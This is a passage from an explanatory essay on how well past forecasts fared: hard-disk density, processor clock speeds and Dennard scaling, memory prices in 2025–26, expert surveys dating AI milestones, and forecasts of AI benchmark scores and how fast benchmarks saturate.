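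Other forecasters allowed for some slowdown but still predicted too much growth. The research firm IHS assumed growth of 19% a year and projected a density of 1,800 gigabits per square inch for 2016, well above the 1,307 reached in 2017. CDRinfo's *ASTC Says 100 TB HDDs Coming in 2025* (2014) reported an industry roadmap that relied on heat-assisted drives arriving by 2017, but the largest drives in 2024 held 30 TB.

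Rosenthal and Gupta did better in 2014 by assuming that the slow rate would last. They plotted costs falling by 20% a year, the industry's projection, and by a more pessimistic 10%. The storage company Backblaze paid about 5 cents a gigabyte in 2013 and about half that in 2017, a fall of 16% a year.

### Clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it performs per second, usually given in gigahertz (GHz), or billions per second. In late 2000, Intel's most advanced processor, the Pentium 4, ran at 1.5 GHz. According to AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*, Intel expected that by 2005 processors would have at least 400 million transistors and run at 10 GHz on less than 1 volt. A few months later, Intel's Patrick Gelsinger predicted in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that a processor in 2010 would have one billion transistors and a clock speed of 20 to 30 GHz.

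No Intel processor has come close to those speeds. TechPowerUp's *Core i7-980X* describes an Intel desktop chip from March 2010 that ran at 3.33 GHz, and Intel's timeline lists another chip from that year at 3.8 GHz. Intel's top desktop chip from October 2024 peaks at 5.7 GHz, according to Azizi Search's *Intel processor*. The forecast of 10 GHz by 2005 was therefore at least 19 years too early.

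Gelsinger had also helped write a 1989 forecast of processors in 2000. The table compares each forecast with a leading Intel chip from its target year.

| Forecast | Transistors forecast | Actual transistors | Clock speed forecast | Actual clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, for 2000 | 50 million | 42 million | over 0.25 GHz | 1.5 GHz |
| 2001, for 2010 | 1 billion | 1.17 billion | 20–30 GHz | 3.33 GHz |

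Both transistor forecasts came within 20% of the actual figures. The clock speed forecasts were wrong by a factor of about six or more, the first too low and the second too high. Because the same person worked on all four numbers, a difference in skill can't explain the difference in accuracy.

Intel's underestimate of processor speeds in 1989 may have encouraged its later overestimates. Yu, who ran Intel's microprocessor business, reported in *The Future of Microprocessors* (1996) that the company's processors had already beaten the speeds predicted in 1989, because designers had found new ways to get more out of each generation of manufacturing. Yu then predicted 350 million transistors and 4 GHz for 2006. Gelsinger also recalled the 1989 underestimate before making the much bolder forecast for 2010. By 2008 Intel's Core 2 Duo had 410 million transistors but ran at only 2.4 GHz.

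Clock speeds had risen so quickly partly because of a rule that engineers call Dennard scaling. In 1974 Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, set out how to shrink a transistor while keeping its electrical behavior under control. Suppose that engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ, which is about 1.4 for one generation of chips. The effects follow in order:

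- The transistor's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage, falls by a factor of κ.
- The energy of each switch is proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage, so it falls by κ³.
- The transistor can switch κ times as often, so its power, the energy per switch times the switches per second, falls by κ².
- Since κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area, the power used by each square millimeter stays the same.

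Each generation could therefore have twice as many transistors, running 40% faster, without producing more heat. But this depended on lowering the voltage every time. According to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), chip makers had difficulty going below 1 volt, and the insulating layer in each transistor leaked significant current once it was less than seven atoms thick.

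If the voltage stays fixed, the energy of each switch falls only by a factor of κ. When the clock speed rises by the same factor, as before, each transistor uses as much power as the larger one it replaced. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so that area produces twice the heat. After five generations, or about ten years, it would produce 32 times the heat. Even at a constant clock speed, heat would rise by 40% per generation unless designers found savings elsewhere.

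The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concludes that power was the main reason clock speeds slowed. A chip's power use had grown exponentially for years and then leveled off. Transistors could keep shrinking because making them smaller did not require a faster clock. Designers used many of the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. The 2010 chip in the table had six.

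Gelsinger had foreseen much of this. In the 2001 paper, he calculated that if clock speeds kept doubling every two years while voltage fell only slightly, chips would soon need far too much power to be practical. He recommended putting multiple processors on one chip, yet ended the paper with the forecast of 20 to 30 GHz. In a later speech in Tokyo, reported by IT World Canada, he lowered the figure for 2010 to 15 GHz, which was still more than four times too high.

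The industry's shared roadmap contained a similar error, despite a more careful analysis. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002) explained that clock speed had doubled with each generation because faster transistors raised it by a factor of 1.4 and designers raised it by another 1.4 by giving the processor less to do in each step. The steps were becoming too short to divide further, so the 2001 roadmap left out the second factor. It still listed 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. Moore had revised the transistor forecast in the same way in 1975, when one source of growth was running out. But this time the other source, faster transistors, was also about to fail.

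In 2007 the roadmap adopted a limit of 130 watts per chip and cut its forecast of growth in clock speed to 8% a year, which it later lowered to 4%. Kahng admits in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that actual speeds were already visibly flattening in 2007, but the forecasters felt that predicting zero growth would stall innovations in transistors and circuits that other semiconductor products needed. The roadmap's numbers were therefore partly targets, and grading them as pure predictions would be unfair. Other people nevertheless used them as predictions. Kurzweil's chart *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic* uses historical data up to 1999 and the roadmap's figures for 2001 to 2016, according to its source note.

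### Memory prices in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of memory prices failed for a different reason. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing the firm Counterpoint Research, reports that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $200 billion, 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%. Since revenue is price times quantity, the average price must have risen by roughly 350%, to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04).

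The 4% may refer to growth over one quarter instead of the full year. If shipments had grown by 20% over the year, the price would have risen by a factor of 3.9. Other prices suggest an increase at least as large. Buyers with supply contracts paid $8.70 for a standard 16-gigabit chip in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, 5.5 times as much.

A 2025 forecast that DRAM prices would stay the same for a year would have been too low by a factor of about 4.5. Extrapolating Farmer and Lafond's long-run trend for DRAM, a fall of 36% a year, would have done worse, because the actual price was about seven times as high as that forecast. Their random-walk model gives a typical one-year error of only about a factor of 1.5. At the trend rate, prices would take more than four years to fall to the level that the trend forecast gave.

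The price rose because AI data centers needed far more memory than manufacturers could supply. Revenue from the high-bandwidth memory attached to AI chips nearly doubled, and revenue from conventional memory grew even faster, partly because AI agents also run on ordinary servers. Manufacturers supplied barely more bits than before, so buyers bid against each other for them, while shipments of phones and personal computers fell by about 20%. Suppliers expect supply to stay tight into 2028 and beyond.

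Much of the increase in memory prices was profit margin rather than production cost, since the three leading manufacturers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, made record profits. A forecaster could have predicted the cost of producing a gigabit quite well and still been wrong about its price by a factor of four.

The market research firm TrendForce expects the contract price of conventional DRAM to rise by another 10 to 15% in the last quarter of 2026 and to climb faster in early 2027, while Peter Shu, chairman of the memory company Transcend, expects prices to level off. According to TechRadar, almost nobody in the supply chain forecasts a fall, although prices have fallen steeply before. Server memory peaked at about $1 per gigabit in 2018, and DRAM later sold for 20 to 30 cents before climbing to almost $2.

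The hourly rent for a GPU is also a market price, so it can rise or fall with demand even though the chip's peak speed stays the same. If rents rise, customers can get less computing per dollar while manufacturers are selling better chips.

### Physical room and market prices

Extrapolation worked for transistor counts because engineers still had physical room to increase them, but it failed for disk density and clock speed as they neared physical limits, and for memory prices when demand exceeded supply. Moore's 1965 forecast needed no finer manufacturing than the industry already had. Kryder's projections depended on recording techniques that no company was selling. Intel's 10 GHz processor would have had to run on less than 1 volt, and voltages stopped falling at about that level.

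Forecasters could have made at least part of this check in advance. Kryder listed the inventions that disks would need, and Gelsinger calculated how much power faster chips would use. The chip roadmap used the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet.

A known limit does not show when progress will stop. Disk makers passed the supposed limit of 36 gigabits per square inch within ten years. Kahng warned in a 2002 overview that fast processors would probably need a new insulating material in 2007 or later, and the chip industry introduced one, based on hafnium, in 2007. A forecaster who predicted the end of every trend that depended on a future invention would have missed many years of progress in transistors. A nearby limit is a better reason to widen a forecast's range, especially toward slower growth, than to predict a sudden stop.

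The three failures also can't show how often such trends break, because they are well known for having failed. Intel's forecasts are stronger evidence for the distinction, because the same people used the same evidence and predicted one quantity well and the other badly.

Over a year or two, a shortage can raise the price of memory by more than engineering progress lowers it, but over decades competition tends to pull the price back toward the cost of production. This is why memory prices could fall so far despite earlier shortages. The random-walk model treats a price shock as permanent, so its forecasts may be too high for the years after a shortage, even though it greatly underestimates how large the shock can be.

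Price-performance depends on market prices as well as engineering, so a correct forecast of chip speeds can still lead to a wrong forecast of how much computing a budget will buy. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that capital spending by the largest cloud companies will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory taking 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If their 2025 spending is set at 100, total spending would rise from 198 in 2026 to 297 in 2027, but the amount left for everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall from 105 to 95, or about 9%.

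## What expert surveys said about when AI would reach named abilities

Forecasters of chips and disks could extrapolate from past measurements, but nobody had comparable measurements for translating, writing essays or proving theorems. Forecasts of AI abilities have therefore mostly been expert opinions. The earliest came from a few pioneers who volunteered a date. Researchers later put the same questions to large groups of experts.

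### Early predictions

Muehlhauser (2016) traced the guesses I. J. Good made before his 1970 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. In 1959 Good expected "a really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosive development in science in 1978. The event changed slightly from one forecast to the next, but between 1959 and 1970 the predicted date became 15 years later, and it was always 16 to 24 years away.

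Other pioneers were just as hopeful. Simon predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a computer would compose music that critics would value. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

Some prominent people disagreed at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day, and Muehlhauser judges that most of this criticism was correct. But it would have been hard to know in advance who was right. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compares Dreyfus with the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, AI's founding event, and concludes that the scientists should have been the more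 reliable forecasters by all reasonable measures.

A survey from the early 1970s suggests that the field as a whole was more cautious than its famous members. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 63 computer scientists (67 by Muehlhauser's account) when computers would show the intelligence of an adult human. About 27% said within 20 years, or by about 1992, which was far too early. Another 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives the median as fifty years, the third longest among eleven surveys. The true median may have been shorter, because Michie apparently offered no choices between 20 and 50 years.

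### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

Experts' predicted dates for human-level AI commonly differed by fifty years. Their predictions also resembled those of non-experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had much the same spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing they could detect, and that recent predictions probably had the same faults as the failed ones. They rejected the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive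 just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to expect poor forecasts. Experts judge best when they get quick feedback on many similar cases, and people who predict when human-level AI will arrive get none. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that comes from steady work, with Moore's law as their extreme example, from progress that needs a new idea. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, because mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem.

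AI Impacts pointed out a flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that every year equal numbers of people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. After 25 years without AI, the ten-year predictions from the first 15 years have failed, as have the twenty-year predictions from the first five, but none of the thirty-year predictions have. Ten-year predictions then make up three quarters of the failures but only a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore tend to have shorter timelines than the whole collection. If the timelines are similar, later forecasters must have answered differently from earlier ones, which weakens the case that both groups share the same faults.

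AI Impacts also found that predictions from before and after 2000 had very similar spreads. But all six from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time (½ to the sixth power). The people who published dates in the 1950s and 1960s therefore seem to have been optimistic, though six predictions are very few.

Even forecasters who always put AI the same number of years away may not be careless. Someone who thinks AI has the same small chance of arriving every year should give the same number of years whenever they are asked. The remaining support for Armstrong and Sotala's argument is that experts disagree with one another and that their forecasts don't visibly differ from those of amateurs.

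### The Grace surveys

Human-level AI is a poor test of forecasters because the term is vague and the event is far away. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues also asked about nearer, more specific abilities. They contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 replied (21%). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* lists 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. A random group of 24 to 52 respondents forecast when AI would reach each one.

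Grace repeated the survey in 2022, when 740 people replied (17%), and again in 2023. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), widened the pool to six publication venues and received 2,778 replies (15%). It kept the 32 milestones and added seven. In July 2025, Grace wrote in AlexChalk's forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that the results of a 2024 survey would be out soon.

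Low response rates could bias the results if people with strong views reply more often. In 2023, researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average. But only 7.6% of respondents had thought a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The median date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, and it can hide large disagreements. In a separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), nine researchers gave dates ranging from one to 200 years away for a 50% chance of human-level translation.

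### What happened to the milestones

The table compares ten of the 2016 medians with the outcomes. Each forecast date is 2016 plus the published median, rounded to a whole year. A positive error means the ability arrived sooner than the researchers expected. The dates for abilities reached by 2023 come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, a 2023 essay in which the blogger Alexander graded the whole list with the help of three judges.

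| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Signed error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2019 | No well-documented win | −7 or worse |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Good enough in 2019 | +1 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | Robots fold clothes, but no clear match for a person's speed and quality | −4 or worse |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video | 2022 | Near the top in 2019, but not from video | −4 or worse |
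| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | 2021 | +3 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | +4 |
| Write a good high school essay | 2026 | 2023 | +3 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | 2028 | Fast enough in 2026 | +2 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2025 | +25 |
| Prove publishable theorems routinely | 2059 | 2026 | +33 |

AI reached the mathematics milestone decades earlier than the surveys had forecast. The milestone was based on the Putnam competition, a very hard annual contest for North American undergraduates. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The model used far more computation than an ordinary chatbot reply requires, but the milestone doesn't limit computation.

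The table dates publishable theorems to October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The survey's wording also requires the system to come up with the theorems itself, so a strict grader might choose a later date. Even if that date were 2030, the forecast would be 29 years too late.

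Respondents to the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gave AI an even chance of proving such theorems within 22 years, by 2045. That was earlier than the 2016 median but still 19 years later than the date in the table.

In 2016 researchers expected robots to fold laundry about six years before they could outrun people, but the order was the reverse. In April 2026 a humanoid robot built by the Chinese phone maker Honor won a robot half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with a human record of about 57 minutes. The robot's average pace equals about 12 minutes for 5 kilometers, faster than any person has run that distance. Handling household objects may be harder for robots than moving a body, since clothes are soft and never lie the same way twice while a road is fairly predictable, but two physical tasks are too few to establish this.

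The negative errors in the table are less certain than the positive ones, because a milestone may be unmet only because of its wording or because no one has tried to meet it. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human StarCraft 2 players, but it took its information from the game's software, while the survey's milestone requires a system that sees only video of the screen. If AlphaStar counted, the error would be +3 instead of −4 or worse. The survey also defines an ability as feasible once a top laboratory could build it within a year if it chose to. Large laboratories have had little reason to spend a year on Angry Birds, so that milestone may have been feasible for some time without anyone demonstrating it.

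Part of the contrast between mathematics and laundry also comes from when the forecasts are graded. At the end of 2026, a forecast for 2059 can only be too late or unresolved. A forecast for 2022 can be several years too early, but at most six years too late. Comparing average errors would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two groups. Comparing the predicted and actual order of events avoids this problem. Researchers placed publishable theorems last among all 32 milestones and laundry near the front, but the theorems came before laundry.

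### How the wording moved the dates

The wording of a question can make researchers' forecasts look too early or too late. Grace and colleagues randomly chose half the respondents to estimate when the chance of AI reaching an ability would be 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely AI was to reach it within 10, 20 or 50 years. A person with a settled view would give consistent answers to both forms. In 2023, however, answers to the first form put an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, compared with 34 years for the second. The surveys average the two forms because nobody knows which is more accurate.

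Answers differed even more depending on whether the question was about tasks or occupations. The question about tasks defines high-level machine intelligence as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question about occupations asks when machines could do the same for every job. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job, but respondents in every survey predicted that the automation of all jobs would come much later than that of all tasks.

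| Survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the occupation question and the task question drew different answers. People who got the occupation question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Only the task question included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may also have estimated when employers would replace workers, despite the instruction to consider only what was feasible.

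Differences between surveys can be just as misleading. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, well before the 2061 date in Grace's survey. But it defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much easier standard to meet. The earlier date therefore does not show that its respondents were more optimistic.

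These effects limit what we can learn from a survey about any single date. Moore's 1965 forecast was off by a year or two, whereas switching between the two forms of Grace's question moved the answer by 17 years. The effect is smaller for near milestones, but the disagreement over the high school essay shows that it still matters there.

### Were the experts "just right"?

Alexander graded the 2016 survey in 2023 and judged its predictions "just right". By this count, the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% range, when machines failed to beat people at Angry Birds. Alexander was particularly impressed that they had predicted AI would write good high school essays in 2023, the same year the judges thought it could.

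However, the published median for the essay was 2026. Alexander's date probably comes only from the form of the question that asks for years, which tends to produce earlier answers. For sorting unfamiliar images into groups, for example, Alexander's table gives 2020.5. Respondents asked for a year answered 2020, while those asked for a probability gave 50% for 2026.

The researchers look more conservative when their published medians are used. Ten of the milestones that Alexander dated have a legible median in the published list, and AI reached all ten by the median date, on average 2.8 years early. This average leaves out four abilities that were overdue in 2023: Angry Birds, StarCraft, laundry, and learning to beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice.

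The researchers predicted how many abilities AI would reach by 2023 much better than they predicted which ones. About eight of the 32 published medians fell in 2023 or earlier, and Alexander counted eleven milestones as reached, so the researchers had judged the overall pace fairly well, if slightly too slow. But at most four of those eleven were among the eight they had expected by then.

Alexander shows that the 2022 survey did far worse. By 2023, AI had reached nine milestones, all earlier than the survey's median forecasts, and respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. AI had reached some of them before the survey took place. For example, the poker program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019, but respondents in 2022 expected AI to reach that standard in 2027.

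ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey, met five more milestones that respondents had expected to take 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years, so confusion over questions about past achievements does not explain all the errors. Respondents also predicted the order of the milestones poorly. The correlation between the expected and actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 would mean no relation.

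Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for an easy, medium or hard problem, and give the same number whenever they are asked. If so, a forecast date would slip by six years between 2016 and 2022, whereas it would not slip at all if people had a stable view of when something would happen. The median milestone slipped by three years, halfway between the two. In 2016 many medium-looking problems were five to ten years away, so the habit did little harm, but by 2022 AI was about to solve them.

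The mathematics forecasts do not fit this account. By Alexander's figures, the forecast date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027 between the two surveys, and the date for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037. Researchers had clearly responded to new evidence, and the revised Putnam forecast was only about two years late. The correlation across all 32 tasks can be low even if the forecast for one of them is good.

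Respondents revised their forecasts again between 2022 and 2023. The expected dates for the 32 milestones included in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, while the date for outperforming people at all tasks moved 13 years earlier. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers are not trained forecasters and that the framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of any particular answer. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess.

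### From too early to too late

Famous forecasters of the 1950s and 1960s predicted AI too early, often by decades, but experts surveyed since 2016 have more often predicted it too late, at least for abilities that need no robot. Experts continued to underestimate progress after Alexander's essay. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had underestimated it, though by less than superforecasters and the public. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

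Researchers may have overcorrected for the early failures. Muehlhauser found that by the mid-1970s most of them had recognized how hard human-level AI would be and had become wary of promising too much. In 1984 senior researchers publicly warned their colleagues about inflated expectations. But overcorrection cannot explain why the 2022 respondents overlooked a poker program from three years earlier.

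Alexander's account could explain errors in both directions even if forecasters' temperament never changed. Someone who always places a hard problem 20 years away will be too early when progress is slow and too late when it is fast. Good's dates stayed about that far away throughout the 1960s, and the dates in Armstrong and Sotala's database clustered there too. A chip forecaster who made the same mistake would have seen it in the next year's transistor count. Most of the survey's milestones had no such count, and forecasters often had no clear sign that a date was too late until AI reached the milestone.

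The reversal is only partial, because the comparison is between a few famous optimists and large surveys, and Michie's respondents were much less optimistic than Good or Simon. The reversal also does not show whether the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations are right, since most of their dates are still decades away. Moving every date earlier to correct for recent errors would have improved the forecasts for mathematics but made the one for laundry worse.

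## Forecasts of benchmark scores, and how quickly tests are exhausted

Researchers who forecast when AI would fold laundry or prove theorems had few ways to measure progress toward those abilities. Benchmarks provide more data, because the best score can rise many times before it nears the maximum. Forecasts of benchmark scores can also have short deadlines, so forecasters can learn within a year how accurate their forecasts were.

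### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks. MATH contains problems from competitions for strong high school students, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from exams at high school to professional level. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognize actions in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether it can classify images altered to fool it. For each benchmark, forecasters gave probability distributions for the best score as of June 30 in each year from 2022 to 2025.

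| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 too low |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 too low |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 too high |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that any system would score above 20% on MATH by then. They had predicted a score of about 52% in June 2025, so AI reached 50% almost three years earlier than they expected.

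The MATH forecast would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. Google published the score of 50.3%, from a language model called Minerva, on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. The best score until then was about 7%, below the forecast of 12.7%. A record changes only when someone publishes a better result, so the error on a particular day can depend on luck. An error measured in years depends less on the exact deadline, because AI would still have passed 50% about three years earlier than forecast.

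The contest offered only $5,000 in prizes per benchmark for four years of forecasts, or about $20 per question for each of the 60 to 70 participants. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution they could enter on some questions. But better-paid forecasters with no such limit also failed to predict the jump. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score for 2026. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their distribution for 2026.

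Some forecasters did much better in the second year. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares several forecasts for June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts, published in July 2022, and the crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but their forecasts for MMLU were again far too low. Their median forecast for MMLU in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

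Steinhardt had listed possible improvements and estimated how many points each might add to the MATH score. For example, more mathematical training text might add 5 points, and better prompting for step-by-step reasoning might add 3 to 5. Steinhardt later thought that most of the gain came from a larger model trained on more data, and from training it on its own correct step-by-step solutions. The list had left out the growth in general training data, so the forecast was better than the reasoning behind it. Two good forecasts by one person are also weak evidence that the method works.

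### The AI Digest survey

The website AI Digest ran a larger survey between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. It asked what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025, and 421 people answered at least some of the questions. Epoch AI later helped analyze the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
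|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in Python software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | Hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

RE-Bench, a benchmark from the AI evaluation organization METR, uses a different scale from the others. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code provided with each problem, and a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts.

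The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact, and those for SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld were within 13 points. The intervals were meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and on average about 81% did. But fewer than half of the respondents gave usable intervals, and five outcomes are too few to show that the group is well calibrated in general.

Several things made the forecasts easier. The deadline was only about a year away, and respondents knew that AI companies were working hard to improve on some of these tests. Anthropic, for example, often put SWE-bench Verified first when it announced a new model. Tasks with quick, automatic scoring also suited the new reasoning models, which AI companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. Many respondents gave these reasons for their high forecasts.

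The overall median forecast of 40% was so accurate partly because of when the survey ran. While it was open, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and reported that it scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. People who answered before the announcement were forecasting a full year ahead, but AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* shows that o3 had already exceeded their median forecast. According to Epoch AI, the forecasts made afterwards were somewhat too high. The overall median combined these with the earlier, lower forecasts. If the survey had closed a few weeks earlier, o3 would have surprised its respondents much as Minerva surprised Steinhardt's.

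The Cybench forecast was the least accurate, missing by 20 points. Epoch AI read respondents' few dozen written explanations and found two likely reasons. Some respondents judged the tasks to be hard and didn't extrapolate from past scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking might attract scrutiny. AI Digest had also told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

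Respondents overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified by about 7 points. Some started from the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for o3, a figure that AI Digest later declined to count because the model had five attempts at each problem. Others expected the score to climb quickly to a ceiling of about 90%. Across all of Epoch AI's runs of many different models, 87% of the problems were solved at least once. The median forecast therefore implied that one model would solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined.

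The outcomes are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested two strong competing models. The makers of OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period.

The respondents were also an unusual group, recruited mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% had some experience of working on or studying AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, whereas the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey gave an even chance of this by 2047. The good forecasts therefore came from a group that expected fast progress, in a year when progress was fast. But within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmark scores no better than the rest.

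The same people were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. AI Digest's starting figure was out of date here too, at $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the correct figure, the highest growth many respondents assumed, would have given only $19.2 billion. They also overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2%, about three times the actual share.

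### How long benchmarks have lasted

AI systems have come close to the maximum score on several benchmarks within a few years of the benchmarks' release. The table shows four examples, along with a recent test on which AI systems scored very low when it was released.

| Benchmark | Launch | First best score | Saturation or latest score | What people involved in making it expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
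| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | 86.4% in March 2023, close to expert level (89.8%) | A test harder than earlier ones, on which models were far below people |
| MATH | January 2021 | About 7% | Of little use for comparing the best models by late 2024 | Little progress from larger models alone |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Under 2% | 94% by September 2026 | The hardest problems might resist AI for several years |
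| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% | 97.6% in September 2026 | Some problems might resist AI for decades |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 2026 | 3% | Not saturated at launch | No date given |

Epoch AI designed FrontierMath with more than 60 mathematicians because older tests could no longer separate the best models. Its first three tiers run from hard undergraduate problems to research questions that a doctoral student might meet early on. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, forecast that AI might not solve the hardest of these for several years. The history of the tests comes from henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

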